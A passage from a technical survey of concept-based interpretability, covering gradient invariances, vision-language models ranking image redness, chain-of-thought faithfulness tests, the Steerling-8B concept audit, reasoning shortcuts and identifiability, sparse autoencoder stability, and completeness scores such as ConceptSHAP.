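The constraint also does not limit how much a person has to keep in mind. A weighted sum of 33,000 concepts has no curvature, so it fully satisfies the constraint. Barbiero and colleagues argue that using few concepts helps in some settings but is not a universal requirement. The number of concepts surely matters for a user with limited time, and an analyst would have to limit it separately. The theory takes the user's class of functions as given, but finding out which functions real users can handle would require a study with people.

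### Penalties and guarantees

An engineer can apply each constraint as a penalty during training. The objective is then

task loss + λ₁ × (wrongly ordered pairs) + λ₂ × (gradient violation) + λ₃ × (curvature),

averaged over the training examples, with positive weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. This works for any differentiable network, but it only encourages the invariances, and only near the training data.

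Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with networks that have two inputs and one concept. They applied the gradient penalty at a single point, (0.7, 0.8). After about 1,000 passes through the data, the violation there was about as low as in a network with a built-in bottleneck. Away from that point, the output still varied in directions that the concept did not capture, while the bottleneck network had no violation anywhere. Penalising more points would presumably have narrowed the gap, so the experiment shows that the two approaches can differ, but not how large the difference usually is.

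A penalty is useful when the user's limits are a matter of degree. In another experiment, the researchers fitted noisy data from a polynomial, and the fitted curve became steadily straighter as they raised the penalty's weight λ₃ from 0.00001 to 10. An architecture that allows only straight lines would not let the user choose how straight the curve should be.

For the second and third invariances, the architectural guarantee holds for all inputs, even those unlike the training data. But it covers only the predicted concepts, not the encoder's mistakes, as with the guarantee for the rulebook model described earlier.

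The theory also borrows from physics. It describes the parameters as a particle moving through a landscape whose height is the training objective, and it derives an update rule from the laws of motion:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (θₜ − θₜ₋₁) − η∇V(θₜ),

where V is the objective and η the step size. This is gradient descent with momentum but without friction, and it need not settle at a minimum. With V = ½θ², η = 1 and two starting values of 1, the parameter runs through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats the cycle forever. Ordinary momentum methods multiply the middle term by a number below 1, which acts as friction. The constraints and architectures do not depend on the analogy, so this is no objection to them.

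### Redness in three vision-language models

Researchers often use a vision-language model to label concepts, which saves the cost of human annotation. Barbiero and colleagues tested whether three such models rank images by redness correctly. They made a series of increasingly red copies of an image of a handwritten digit. For CLIP, they compared each copy's representation with that of the word "red". They showed Moondream2 and Qwen2 two copies side by side and asked which was redder, taking the majority of three answers.

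The three models usually disagreed with one another and often ranked images in the wrong order. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answer when two images swapped places. No concept score could produce such answers, because a score ranks two images the same way regardless of their positions.

The researchers then corrected Moondream2's ranking without retraining the model. They made a set of reference images ordered by redness, matched each test image to the reference image with the most similar latent representation, and ranked the test images by their matches. This ranking agreed perfectly with the true order. The image encoder therefore seems to retain the information about redness, and the errors probably arise when the model turns that information into an answer.

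The test covers one concept in simple images. When redness is the main thing that varies, the nearest reference image is likely to be similarly red, which may not be true of ordinary photographs. CLIP dates from 2021 and Moondream2 from 2024, so newer models may make better annotators. Still, the swapped answers are a good reason to check generated labels for consistency before training on them.

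### Written chains of thought

Language models can write out their reasoning along with an answer, and users often read this chain of thought as an explanation. For it to be one, the second invariance requires the prediction's gradients to lie in the span of the gradients of the written reasoning. Barbiero and colleagues repeatedly prompted the language model Qwen2.5 for an answer with reasoning and found violations of this requirement above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the information used to predict the next word is largely independent of the information in the reasoning.

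That conclusion is stronger than the number supports. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. If the reasoning's gradients span 100 of 4,096 dimensions, a random output direction would have an expected violation of 1 − 100/4,096, or about 0.98. By comparison, 0.8 would indicate a substantial connection. It is hard to tell whether 0.8 is high or low without knowing how many dimensions the gradients span.

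Gradients may also miss the most obvious way written reasoning could affect the answer, which is that the model uses the words it has written as input for what follows. If it has written "the fruit is small", replacing "small" with "large" is a discrete change, and a gradient describes only the effect of tiny continuous changes. Editing the reasoning and observing whether the answer changes would be a more direct test.

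### Steerling-8B and its 500 concepts

The largest audit concerns a model designed to use concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Between its main network and its output layer, the model splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = supervised concepts + unsupervised concepts + residual.

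The supervised part is a sum of learned vectors, one for each named concept, weighted by how strongly the concept is active. The unsupervised part has the same form, but its concepts have no labels. The residual is whatever remains, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. The split alone therefore does not restrict what the prediction can use. Training discourages reliance on the residual by randomly dropping it. Because the output layer is linear, we can calculate exactly how much each part contributes to a word's score.

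Barbiero and colleagues examined how many of the roughly 33,000 supervised concepts a prediction depends on. They used the concept-based hidden state in place of the next-word scores, since the two differ only by a linear map. They then kept the K most active concepts and measured the violation, which is how much of the hidden state's gradients lay outside the span of those concepts' gradients. It fell below 0.1 at about K = 500, or 1.5% of the supervised concepts.

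A test with all the concepts would have been uninformative. According to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), Steerling-8B computes 33,732 supervised concepts from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so their gradients could span the entire space. A test with 500 concepts is more demanding. If the researchers took gradients with respect to this hidden state, 500 random directions would span only about 12% of its dimensions.

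But the audit left out the model's roughly 101,000 unsupervised concepts, so the figure of 500 describes how concentrated the supervised part is, not how much of the complete prediction passes through named concepts. The low violation also contrasts less with the chains of thought than Barbiero and colleagues suggest, because Steerling-8B computes the tested hidden state partly from those same concepts.

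The developers' own measure does not isolate the contribution of the named concepts either. Madsen and colleagues add the absolute contributions of the supervised (named) and unsupervised (unnamed) concepts, then divide by the total for those two parts and the residual. If the named concepts add 1 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 8 and the residual 1, the measure is 0.9, although the named concepts supply only a tenth of the total.

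Five hundred concepts are still too many for a person to inspect for each prediction, so Barbiero and colleagues switched off all but the 16 most active concepts and repeated the test. The violation followed the curve √(1 − K/16) and reached zero at K = 16. The geometry implies this curve when 16 independent concepts determine the output, since K of them cover K/16 of its directions. The result therefore confirms that the intervention worked as intended, but it is not a discovery about the original model.

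The square root indicates that the researchers plotted the root of the violation defined above. If they used the same scale for the full set of concepts, a value of 0.1 corresponds to a violation of only 0.01, so the result for 500 concepts is stronger than it looks. Restricting the model to 16 concepts made its predictions worse, and Barbiero and colleagues do not propose it for practical use.

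## When data determine which concepts a model has learned

Research on identifiability treats concepts as hidden variables behind the data. When a person writes a digit, for example, the number they have in mind determines both the image and its label, and a model trained on such images has to infer that number. On this view, an explanation in terms of learned concepts is sound only if the data and the model's assumptions uniquely determine what those concepts mean, apart from unimportant differences such as the order in which the model lists them.

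Accurate predictions are not enough to meet this requirement. In an earlier example, a user who had swapped the names "round" and "small" could still predict every answer of the rule "round and small means apple". With identifiability theory, one can count the alternatives that fit the data and work out what extra information would eliminate them.

### Matching a model's variables to a person's concepts

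*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes explanation as communication between a machine and a particular person. Both observe the same input, which the machine turns into its own variables and the person turns into concepts they can name. The person's concepts need not be the causes of what they see. For example, most people recognise a ripe apple by its redness without knowing the biological processes that made it ripe.

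The paper imagines giving the person a set of knobs, one for each concept, and a display of the machine's variables. If turning the "size" knob moves one variable in a regular way, the person can call that variable "size". This works when the two sets are aligned, which means that each learned variable has the form

ĉⱼ = μⱼ(c_π(j), Nⱼ).

Here π(j) is the one concept that variable j responds to, and Nⱼ is independent noise. Averaged over the noise, μⱼ must always rise or always fall as that concept increases. Every concept the person is supposed to recognise needs at least one variable that responds to it.

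Marconato, Passerini and Teso prove that responding to a single concept is equivalent to disentanglement, a property that researchers often associate with interpretability. Alignment is stricter because it also requires the variable to rise or fall steadily as the concept increases. Here are three variables that could represent the size of a fruit. The third also depends on redness, which is 1 for the strawberry and the apple and 0 for the watermelon.

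| Variable | Strawberry, 3 cm | Apple, 8 cm | Watermelon, 25 cm | Disentangled | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diameter ÷ 25 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 from 5 to 15 cm, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| average of (diameter ÷ 25) and redness | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.5 | no | no |

The middle variable depends only on size, but a value of 0 could mean either a strawberry or a watermelon. For yes-or-no concepts, the extra condition excludes only variables whose average never changes, so a variable that is 1 when the fruit is not round still counts as aligned with "round".

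The paper also proves that aligned variables have no leakage, by its definition of leakage. But using the knobs requires changing one concept while keeping the others fixed, and an ordinary collection of photographs may contain no such changes.

### Sixteen maps that give the right labels

A model can get every label right without being aligned. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network predicts concepts and fixed logical knowledge connects them to the label. Engineers usually train these models without concept annotations. A model takes a reasoning shortcut if it fits the labels as well as possible using concepts that lack their intended meaning.

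*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a tutorial on these shortcuts, works through a task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the label is 1 if exactly one is true. Suppose the concepts are "round" and "small", and the data contain apples, watermelons, strawberries and pineapples. Pineapples are neither round nor small. The table shows the true values of (round, small) and four ways a model could represent them.

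| Fruit | Label | True values | Intended | Names swapped | Both negated | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Pineapple | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Watermelon | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Strawberry | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

All four give the right labels. Let α be the map from true concept values to learned ones. It can send each of the four fruits to any of four states, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. The labels are right if α sends watermelons and strawberries to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and apples and pineapples to (1, 1) or (0, 0). That leaves two options per fruit, so 2⁴ = 16 maps give the right labels, and only one of them is intended.

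More photographs of the same fruits would not help, because the 16 maps agree on every label. In general, if q* is the true rule from concepts to labels, the number of maps that fit is the number of α for which

q*(α(c)) = q*(c) for every combination c in the data.

When the data contain every combination and M of them share a label, that label contributes a factor of Mᴹ to the count. With three concepts and a label for whether an odd number of them are true, the count is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. Missing combinations leave α less constrained. If the data contain no pineapples, α can send (0, 0) to any combination, and the count for the two-concept task doubles to 32.

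In the two-concept task, annotating one concept is enough to determine both. If the model must output "round" for apples, only (1, 1) also gives the right label. The same holds for the other three fruits, so only one map remains, and "small" is correct even though nobody annotated it. The annotations must cover all four kinds of fruit because each kind halves the number of maps, and annotating only apples would leave eight. The two-concept task is unusually favourable. With three concepts, annotating one of them for every input still leaves 2⁸ = 256 maps.

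### Shortcuts in trained models

The tutorial's main example is a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should. If an engineer reuses its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will keep going when there are pedestrians on the road.

Marconato and colleagues trained a model on real driving scenes with 21 concepts and measured its F1 score, which is 1 when a model makes no false or missed detections. The model scored 0.71 for driving decisions but 0.39 for concepts. Adding concept annotations raised the concept score to 0.61 and lowered the decision score to 0.68. A model that learned its concepts from annotations alone reached only 0.60 for concepts, so they are hard to detect even with annotations. The gap of about 0.2 between the concept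 scores with and without annotations is therefore a better indication of how much shortcuts lower the score than the gap between 0.39 and 1.

The researchers tested separate processing of each concept on simpler tasks, collecting 30 runs of each model that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Without separate processing, every run had learned a shortcut on the three-concept task above, and 83% to 100% had, depending on the type of model, when the task was to add two handwritten digits. With it, none had on either task. In the two-concept fruit task, separate processing would still leave one shortcut, which negates both concepts. Negating all the concepts in the three-concept task would not fit the labels, because it turns an odd number of true concepts into an even number.

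Separate processing suits two digits in two images better than "round" and "small", which are properties of one object. It also stopped working when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. With separate processing, no single additional remedy raised any model's concept score above 0.54. Combining concept annotations with a penalty that spreads predictions over all digits gave scores of 0.88 and 0.99 for two of the models, but only 0.42 for the third. In another experiment, training on both the sum and the product of the digits brought all three models to at least 0.98. A wrong digit that gives the right sum will often give the wrong product.

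Later work tries to use fewer annotations. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image per digit serves as an anchor, and the model favours the assignment in which images resemble their anchors. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) also reports large benefits from such prototypes. This solution requires little labelling for digits, where examples of the same concept look alike. It may work less well for a concept such as "small".

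When the data don't determine which candidate is correct, *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that the model should spread its probability evenly over the candidates. For an apple, (1, 1) and (0, 0) each get a probability of ½, so both concepts score 0.5. The model also has to represent that the two values are equal for an apple. If it treated them as independent, it would give a probability of ½ to exactly one being true, but the correct probability is 0. Many neuro-symbolic models do assume independence, and they end up committing to one candidate without evidence for it.

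### When the model learns the rule as well

An ordinary concept bottleneck model also learns its label predictor q, so there are more ways to fit the labels. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. A model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones, except possibly for their order and a reversible change to each, such as exchanging 0 and 1, and if q undoes these differences before applying the true rule. Any other combination of α and q that fits the labels perfectly is a joint reasoning shortcut.

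In the fruit task, a predictor that outputs 1 for k of the four concept states leaves k²(4 − k)² suitable maps. Over all 16 predictors, this gives 36 + 96 + 36 = 168 combinations of map and predictor. Eight have the intended semantics, because the two concepts can appear in either order and each can be negated. The other 160 are joint shortcuts, compared with 15 shortcuts when the rule is fixed. In one of the simplest, the encoder sets "round" to 1 for watermelons and strawberries and to 0 for the other fruits, and q outputs this value, so the concept layer contains only the answer.

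Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics under these conditions:

- Each input determines its true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- Dividing probability between two concept states with different labels never makes the model more confident of a label.
- No joint shortcut exists in which both α and q are deterministic.

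Adding two digits satisfies the last condition if the same encoder reads both images and the data contain every pair. If the encoder gave two different digits i and j the same representation, the label predictor would receive the same input for the pairs (i, i) and (i, j). Their sums differ, so it would get at least one of them wrong. The encoder must therefore represent all ten digits differently, and only the name of each digit is left undetermined. If the label is only whether the sum is odd, the encoder can give 3 and 5 the same representation, because replacing one with the other never changes the label.

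The experiments match this analysis. The table shows F1 scores for a concept bottleneck model trained without concept annotations. The researchers matched the model's concepts to the true ones as well as possible before scoring them, and gave the label predictor the true concepts as input when scoring it. The third task sorts pictures of simple objects into classes defined by a logical formula.

| Task | Labels | Concepts | Label predictor |
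|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Classes of simple objects | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Most bottleneck models do train on concept annotations, but these address only part of the problem. In another test, the researchers trained the odd-or-even model on every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit these data by computing whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtracting the second value from the first. For an odd digit followed by an even one, this correctly gives 1 − 0 = 1, but for the excluded pairs it gives 0 − 1 = −1.

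| Supervision besides the labels | Label score, familiar pairs | Label score, even then odd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True concepts paired with labels, for q only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept annotations for every image | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The label predictor can mislabel a combination of concepts it has never received, even when the concepts are correct. With both kinds of supervision, it scored only 0.69 on the new pairs when given the true concepts directly.

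The researchers then tried to improve concepts in the odd-or-even and simple-object tasks without annotating every image. Making the model reconstruct its input did not improve the concepts, nor did spreading its predictions evenly over the concept values. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent altered copies of an image alike and different images differently, stopped the model from merging digits but did not make the learned concepts match the true ones. Only concept annotations improved all the measures.

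The theorem is hard to use as a safety check on a new task, because counting the shortcuts requires knowing the true rule and which concept combinations appear in the data. Even for a known set of constraints, finding out whether shortcuts exist can take a lot of computation. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies how much.

### Concept discovery as reconstructing a hidden process

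Without labels or annotations, the activations are the only evidence about the concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats concept discovery as reconstructing the process that generated those activations. Its latent concept generative model consists of a concept distribution Q, which gives the probability of each concept value, and a mixing kernel K, which gives the probability of each activation pattern given the concept value. Together, Q and K determine how often each pattern occurs. They also determine a concept extractor, which uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable concepts from a pattern.

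Two models can predict the same activations and still have different extractors. The paper's example has only two patterns, u and v. We can think of u as an active unit and v as the same unit when inactive.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept distribution | a: ¾, b: ¼ | c: ½, d: ½ |
| Mixing kernel | a gives u with probability ⅔ and v with ⅓; b always gives v | c always gives u; d always gives v |
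| Probability of u | ¾ × ⅔ = ½ | ½ |
| Extractor's output for u | a | c |
| Extractor's output for v | a or b, with probability ½ each | d |

In model 1, concept a is common but often fails to activate the unit, while in model 2, concept c is less common but always activates it. Observing the unit for longer cannot show which model is right, and renaming the concepts does not make the extractors agree.

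The paper's intersection theorem states when the data do settle it. A re-encoding τ replaces each concept value with another without merging any. The analyst has to decide in advance which concept distributions and which kernels to allow. Let T_Q be the set of re-encodings that turn Q into another allowed distribution, and T_K the set that an allowed change of kernel can compensate for, so that K = K′τ. If

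T_Q ∩ T_K ⊆ G,

where G is a group of harmless changes such as renaming, then the data determine the model up to the changes in G. Assumptions about the concepts and assumptions about the mixing can each be too weak alone and still suffice together, much as the sum and the product did for digits.

The theorem requires every allowed distribution to cover the whole concept space. It also requires every allowed kernel to consist of a continuous, reversible function followed by a noise process that is the same for all kernels. The kernels in the two-symbol example violate the second requirement because one is noisy and the other is not.

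Suppose two independent concepts each have variance 1, and a model's activations are a reversible linear function of them. Any reversible linear change to the concepts can be offset by changing that function, so the activations stay the same. Requiring the changed concepts to be independent with variance 1 rules out all but rotations and reflections. Now suppose each concept is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Rotating by 45 degrees gives the new variables (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2. Exactly one of these is always 0, so they are not independent, and the assumptions rule this rotation out. If both concepts were normally distributed, the rotated variables would remain independent, and the data could not distinguish them from the original concepts.

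The general result, from independent component analysis, is that the concepts are identifiable if at most one of them is normally distributed. Squires and Ravikumar state that the concepts are identifiable up to renaming. But reversing a concept's sign also satisfies their conditions, so the data do not determine whether a model has learned a concept or its opposite.

In dictionary learning, suppose that each input has at most s active concepts. The data then determine the concepts, up to renaming and rescaling, if any 2s concept directions are linearly independent. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet this condition for s = 1 but not for s = 2, where the activations (1, 1) could contain either one unit of the third concept or one unit of each of the other two. The covering requirement also means that every combination of s concepts must occur. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not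 enforce the independence condition, and real concepts are unlikely to occur in every combination.

Dictionary learning also assumes that activations are linear in the concepts. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that training on class labels can make them linear. The proof assumes that the label probabilities depend on weighted sums of the hidden variables, with weights W. The rank of W is the number of independent sums. If the network's representation has at least that many dimensions, the part of the optimal representation that affects the labels is linear in the hidden variables. With fewer dimensions, the optimum is generally nonlinear. In simulations with eight independent sums, nonlinear encoders fitted the labels better than linear ones below eight dimensions, and both fitted almost perfectly with eight or more. When the hidden variables are also sparse and their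 directions meet the condition above, sparse methods can recover them individually, even if they outnumber the dimensions.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

Nobody knows the true concepts behind a real network's activations, so researchers test sparse autoencoders by training them several times and comparing the results. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same directions and coefficients, apart from order and sign. Meeting this minimum requirement does not establish that the concepts are real, because starting every run from the same random numbers would also make the results repeatable without making them more likely to be true.

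They identified three obstacles to stability in the widely used TopK autoencoder, which keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the others to 0.

- Coefficients cannot be negative, so the dictionary often needs two opposite directions for one property.
- Directions that are active together can be too similar to separate reliably.
- The encoder is almost linear, which is too simple to find the best coefficients even when the directions are right.

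A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable coefficients. The researchers prove that there are dictionaries for which any continuous encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations within the same error but activates different concepts for some inputs. For example, if the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) can be encoded as the third direction alone or as the sum of the first two. The theorem does not show that every trained autoencoder has such a dictionary.

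They also prove a positive result. Let D be the matrix of directions and z the coefficients. The directions are distinct enough if some small δ satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

whenever z uses only concepts that are active in one or the other of two observed inputs. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the coefficients (1, −1) have a squared length of 2 but produce a vector with a squared length of only 0.4, so δ is at least 0.8. If δ is small, the reconstruction is accurate and the concepts occur in varied enough combinations, different runs must find nearly the same directions and coefficients.

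To address the obstacles, Nelson and colleagues first allowed negative coefficients, then added a penalty that keeps δ small, and then replaced the encoder with one that refines its coefficients in five steps. The table compares pairs of runs. "Overlap" is the number of concepts active in both runs divided by the number active in either, and "directions" is the average cosine similarity of matched directions. Pythia is a small language model.

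| Autoencoder | Synthetic: overlap | Synthetic: directions | Pythia: overlap | Pythia: directions | DINOv2: overlap | DINOv2: directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Penalty added | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

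Each input has 40 active concepts, so an overlap of 0.40 on Pythia means two TopK runs share about 23 of them. Allowing negative coefficients raises the shared number to about 31. The five-step encoder is almost perfectly stable on synthetic data, but it is slightly less stable than TopK on Pythia and clearly less stable on DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to how hard the encoder is to train. Real activations may also violate the assumptions behind the synthetic data.

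The synthetic test puts TopK at a disadvantage because the true coefficients were both positive and negative. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used only positive coefficients in *Beyond SAEs*. With 3,072 true concepts, TopK's directions had a similarity of 0.98 to the true directions. The similarity fell to 0.81 with twice as many concepts and to 0.18 with four times as many. So TopK can succeed under favourable conditions, but nobody knows how many concepts a real network has.

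The method that Choi and colleagues published in October 2026 searches, without an encoder, for the coefficients that best reconstruct each input's activations with few active concepts, then updates the directions. It also corrects the coefficients for a bias towards small values and penalises similar directions that are active together. In 36 comparisons on four small vision and language networks, the average similarity of directions between runs was 0.84 and the average correlation of coefficients was 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six existing autoencoders, and 1.9% and 13.3% above the best existing method on each measure, so the main advance is in the coefficients.

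The additional steps were necessary. With the search alone, 9,767 of the 12,288 directions for Pythia never became active, and the similarity between runs was 0.29. Correcting the coefficients raised the similarity to 0.84 but left 3,191 near-duplicates. The complete method left no near-duplicates and had a similarity of 0.81. In synthetic tests, methods that were more consistent between runs also recovered the true concepts better, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. Consistency is therefore a reasonable substitute measure when the true concepts are unknown, although the synthetic data satisfy linear assumptions that real activations may not. The search needs more computation than an encoder, and the researchers have not tested it on networks with billions of parameters.

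### Whether a useful explanation has to be unique

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* accepts that reasoning shortcuts are harmless to someone who only wants accurate labels that obey the rules. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may still be useful even if it is one of many possible dictionaries. Measured usefulness does not closely follow stability. Nelson and colleagues tested how well their autoencoders' concepts detect known properties of text. TopK had the highest accuracy, 0.909, while the two versions that were more stable than TopK on Pythia reached 0.906 and 0.907. TopK was also the best at removing a misleading correlation by switching concepts off, though the researchers note that this test may favour it. In a similar detection test by Choi and colleagues, the best single concept from their method scored within about 0.01 of TopK's on both language models.

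The reply is convincing when someone can test the result directly. An engineer who switches off a concept to remove a bias can check whether the bias is gone, and it does not matter whether another dictionary would also have worked. A scientist who reports that a network represents a certain concept has no such check, and a second training run might not find that concept. Nelson and colleagues argue that different mechanisms uncovered by two runs cannot both be correct.

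Two dictionaries that differ only in detail can both describe a network correctly, just as "fruit" and "apple" can describe the same object. Choi and colleagues found that a single "beer bottle" direction in a standard autoencoder corresponded to five narrower directions in theirs, including bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. By contrast, a model that identifies a red light in a photograph showing only a pedestrian is wrong, even if the car stops.

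## Whether recovering the output is enough to explain it

An engineer who has found the concepts "round" and "small" in a fruit classifier will want to know whether they account for its predictions. TCAV scores cannot show this, because each score concerns a single concept. Yeh and colleagues point out in their 2022 review that several concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one is still missing. A natural test is whether the concepts together are enough to recover the network's output. Researchers have measured this in several ways, and recent work shows that a good reconstruction of the activations guarantees that the output can be recovered. It is less clear what perfect recovery would establish.

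### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a completeness score for a set of concept directions. They divide an input into parts, such as patches of an image, and multiply each part's activations by each direction. They set products below a threshold to 0 and scale the results for each part to length 1. A decoder D then turns these concept scores back into activations, from which g, the rest of the network, computes a label. The completeness score is

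η = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_network − A_guess).

A_concepts is the highest accuracy any decoder achieves, A_network is the original network's accuracy, and A_guess is the accuracy of random guessing. In practice, the decoder is a small neural network trained for this task.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels every fruit in a population of five apples, three strawberries, one watermelon and one pineapple. Random guessing between "apple" and "not apple" is right half the time.

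| Concepts | Best rule | Accuracy | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | always "apple" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Round | "apple" if round | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Small | "apple" if small | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Both | "apple" if round and small | 1 | 1 |

The score measures accuracy on the true labels, so it is not strictly a measure of completeness for the model's output, and it can exceed 1. In the earlier population of apples, oranges, watermelons and strawberries in equal numbers, a network that calls every small round fruit an apple is 75% accurate because it gets the oranges wrong. If its activations still encode redness, the concepts "round", "small" and "red" allow perfect accuracy, so η = (1 − 0.5)/(0.75 − 0.5) = 2.

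The score also depends on the baseline. For a network that labels these four fruits perfectly, "round" and "small" allow an accuracy of 75%, which gives a score of 0.5. But always answering "not apple" is also 75% accurate and requires no concepts, so the two concepts get half the maximum score without improving accuracy. Using the accuracy of always guessing the most common label as the baseline would correct this.

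### Dividing the score among the concepts

To measure the importance of each concept, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. They call the result ConceptSHAP. With k concepts, the share of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ_S [(k − |S| − 1)! |S|! / k!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts, including the empty one. This is the average increase in completeness when concept i joins the set, taken over every order in which the concepts could be added.

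Two concepts can be added in two orders. In the first table, "round" adds 0.8 if it comes first and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.7. "Small" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the completeness of the full set.
- Concepts that always add the same amount get the same share.
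- A concept that never adds anything gets 0.
- If one completeness score is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The first condition holds only if the score without any concepts is 0, which is another reason to choose the baseline carefully.

ConceptSHAP can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of "round" and "small" is true, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither concept alone improves on guessing, but together they determine the label, so ConceptSHAP gives each half the credit. Yeh and colleagues argue that TCAV might miss such concepts because it considers only the effect of a small step along one direction.

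They also search for new concepts by maximising completeness, with extra terms that favour directions that are close to real image patches and different from one another. In a test on artificial images where only five of fifteen shapes affected the labels, people recognised all five from example patches of the discovered concepts. With older discovery methods, they recognised between 2.75 and 3.9 on average. On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the search found 53 distinct concepts. One of these, a grass texture, was important for recognising squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

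For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. The researchers checked these concepts by adding five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. Before this addition, the network's average score was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

| Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average score after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|
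| worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| not, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| movies, like, love | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The first concept affects the output most, but the second has a larger share of completeness. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second detects mildly negative reviews that the first misses. A concept's share therefore does not measure how strongly it affects the output. The printed shares add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, possibly because the researchers estimated them by regression.

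Four concepts are enough to reach 0.97, but they explain little about how the network weighs praise against criticism in a mixed review. Two are roughly "negative" and two are roughly "positive", so they come close to restating the answer.

### Necessary and sufficient concepts

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) propose three axioms that a measure of a concept's importance should satisfy. They write both the model's output f(x) and the concept c(x) as +1 or −1.

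- Linearity: the measure is a sum over examples, and each example's contribution depends only on its own output, concept value and probability.
- Recursivity: splitting an example into two with the same output and concept value, and the same total probability, changes nothing.
- Similarity: an example contributes more when its output and concept value are close.

The first two axioms imply that the measure has the form Σ p(x) s(f(x), c(x)), where p(x) is the probability of example x. The third axiom allows more than one choice of s. If s(f(x), c(x)) = f(x)c(x), the measure is the average product of output and concept. Feng and colleagues also define two one-sided versions. The average of c(x) over examples with f(x) = 1 measures how necessary the concept is for the class, and the average of f(x) over examples with c(x) = 1 measures how sufficient it is.

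In the population of ten fruits, every apple is small, so the necessity of "small" is 1. But only five of the eight small fruits are apples, so its sufficiency is (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25.

Feng and colleagues connect the completeness score to sufficiency. They use the model's own output as the label, which avoids the problem of scores above 1. For a single yes-or-no concept, the best accuracy is then

½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |average of f(x) when c(x) = ℓ| × P(c(x) = ℓ), for ℓ = +1 and −1.

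The proof considers each concept value separately. For each value, the best decoder always produces the more common output. If the average output for that value is m, the decoder is right in a fraction (1 + |m|)/2 of cases. For "small", the average output is 0.25 for the eight small fruits and −1 for the two large ones. Averaged over all ten fruits, the decoder's accuracy is ½ + ½(0.25 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) = 0.7, the same as in the first table.

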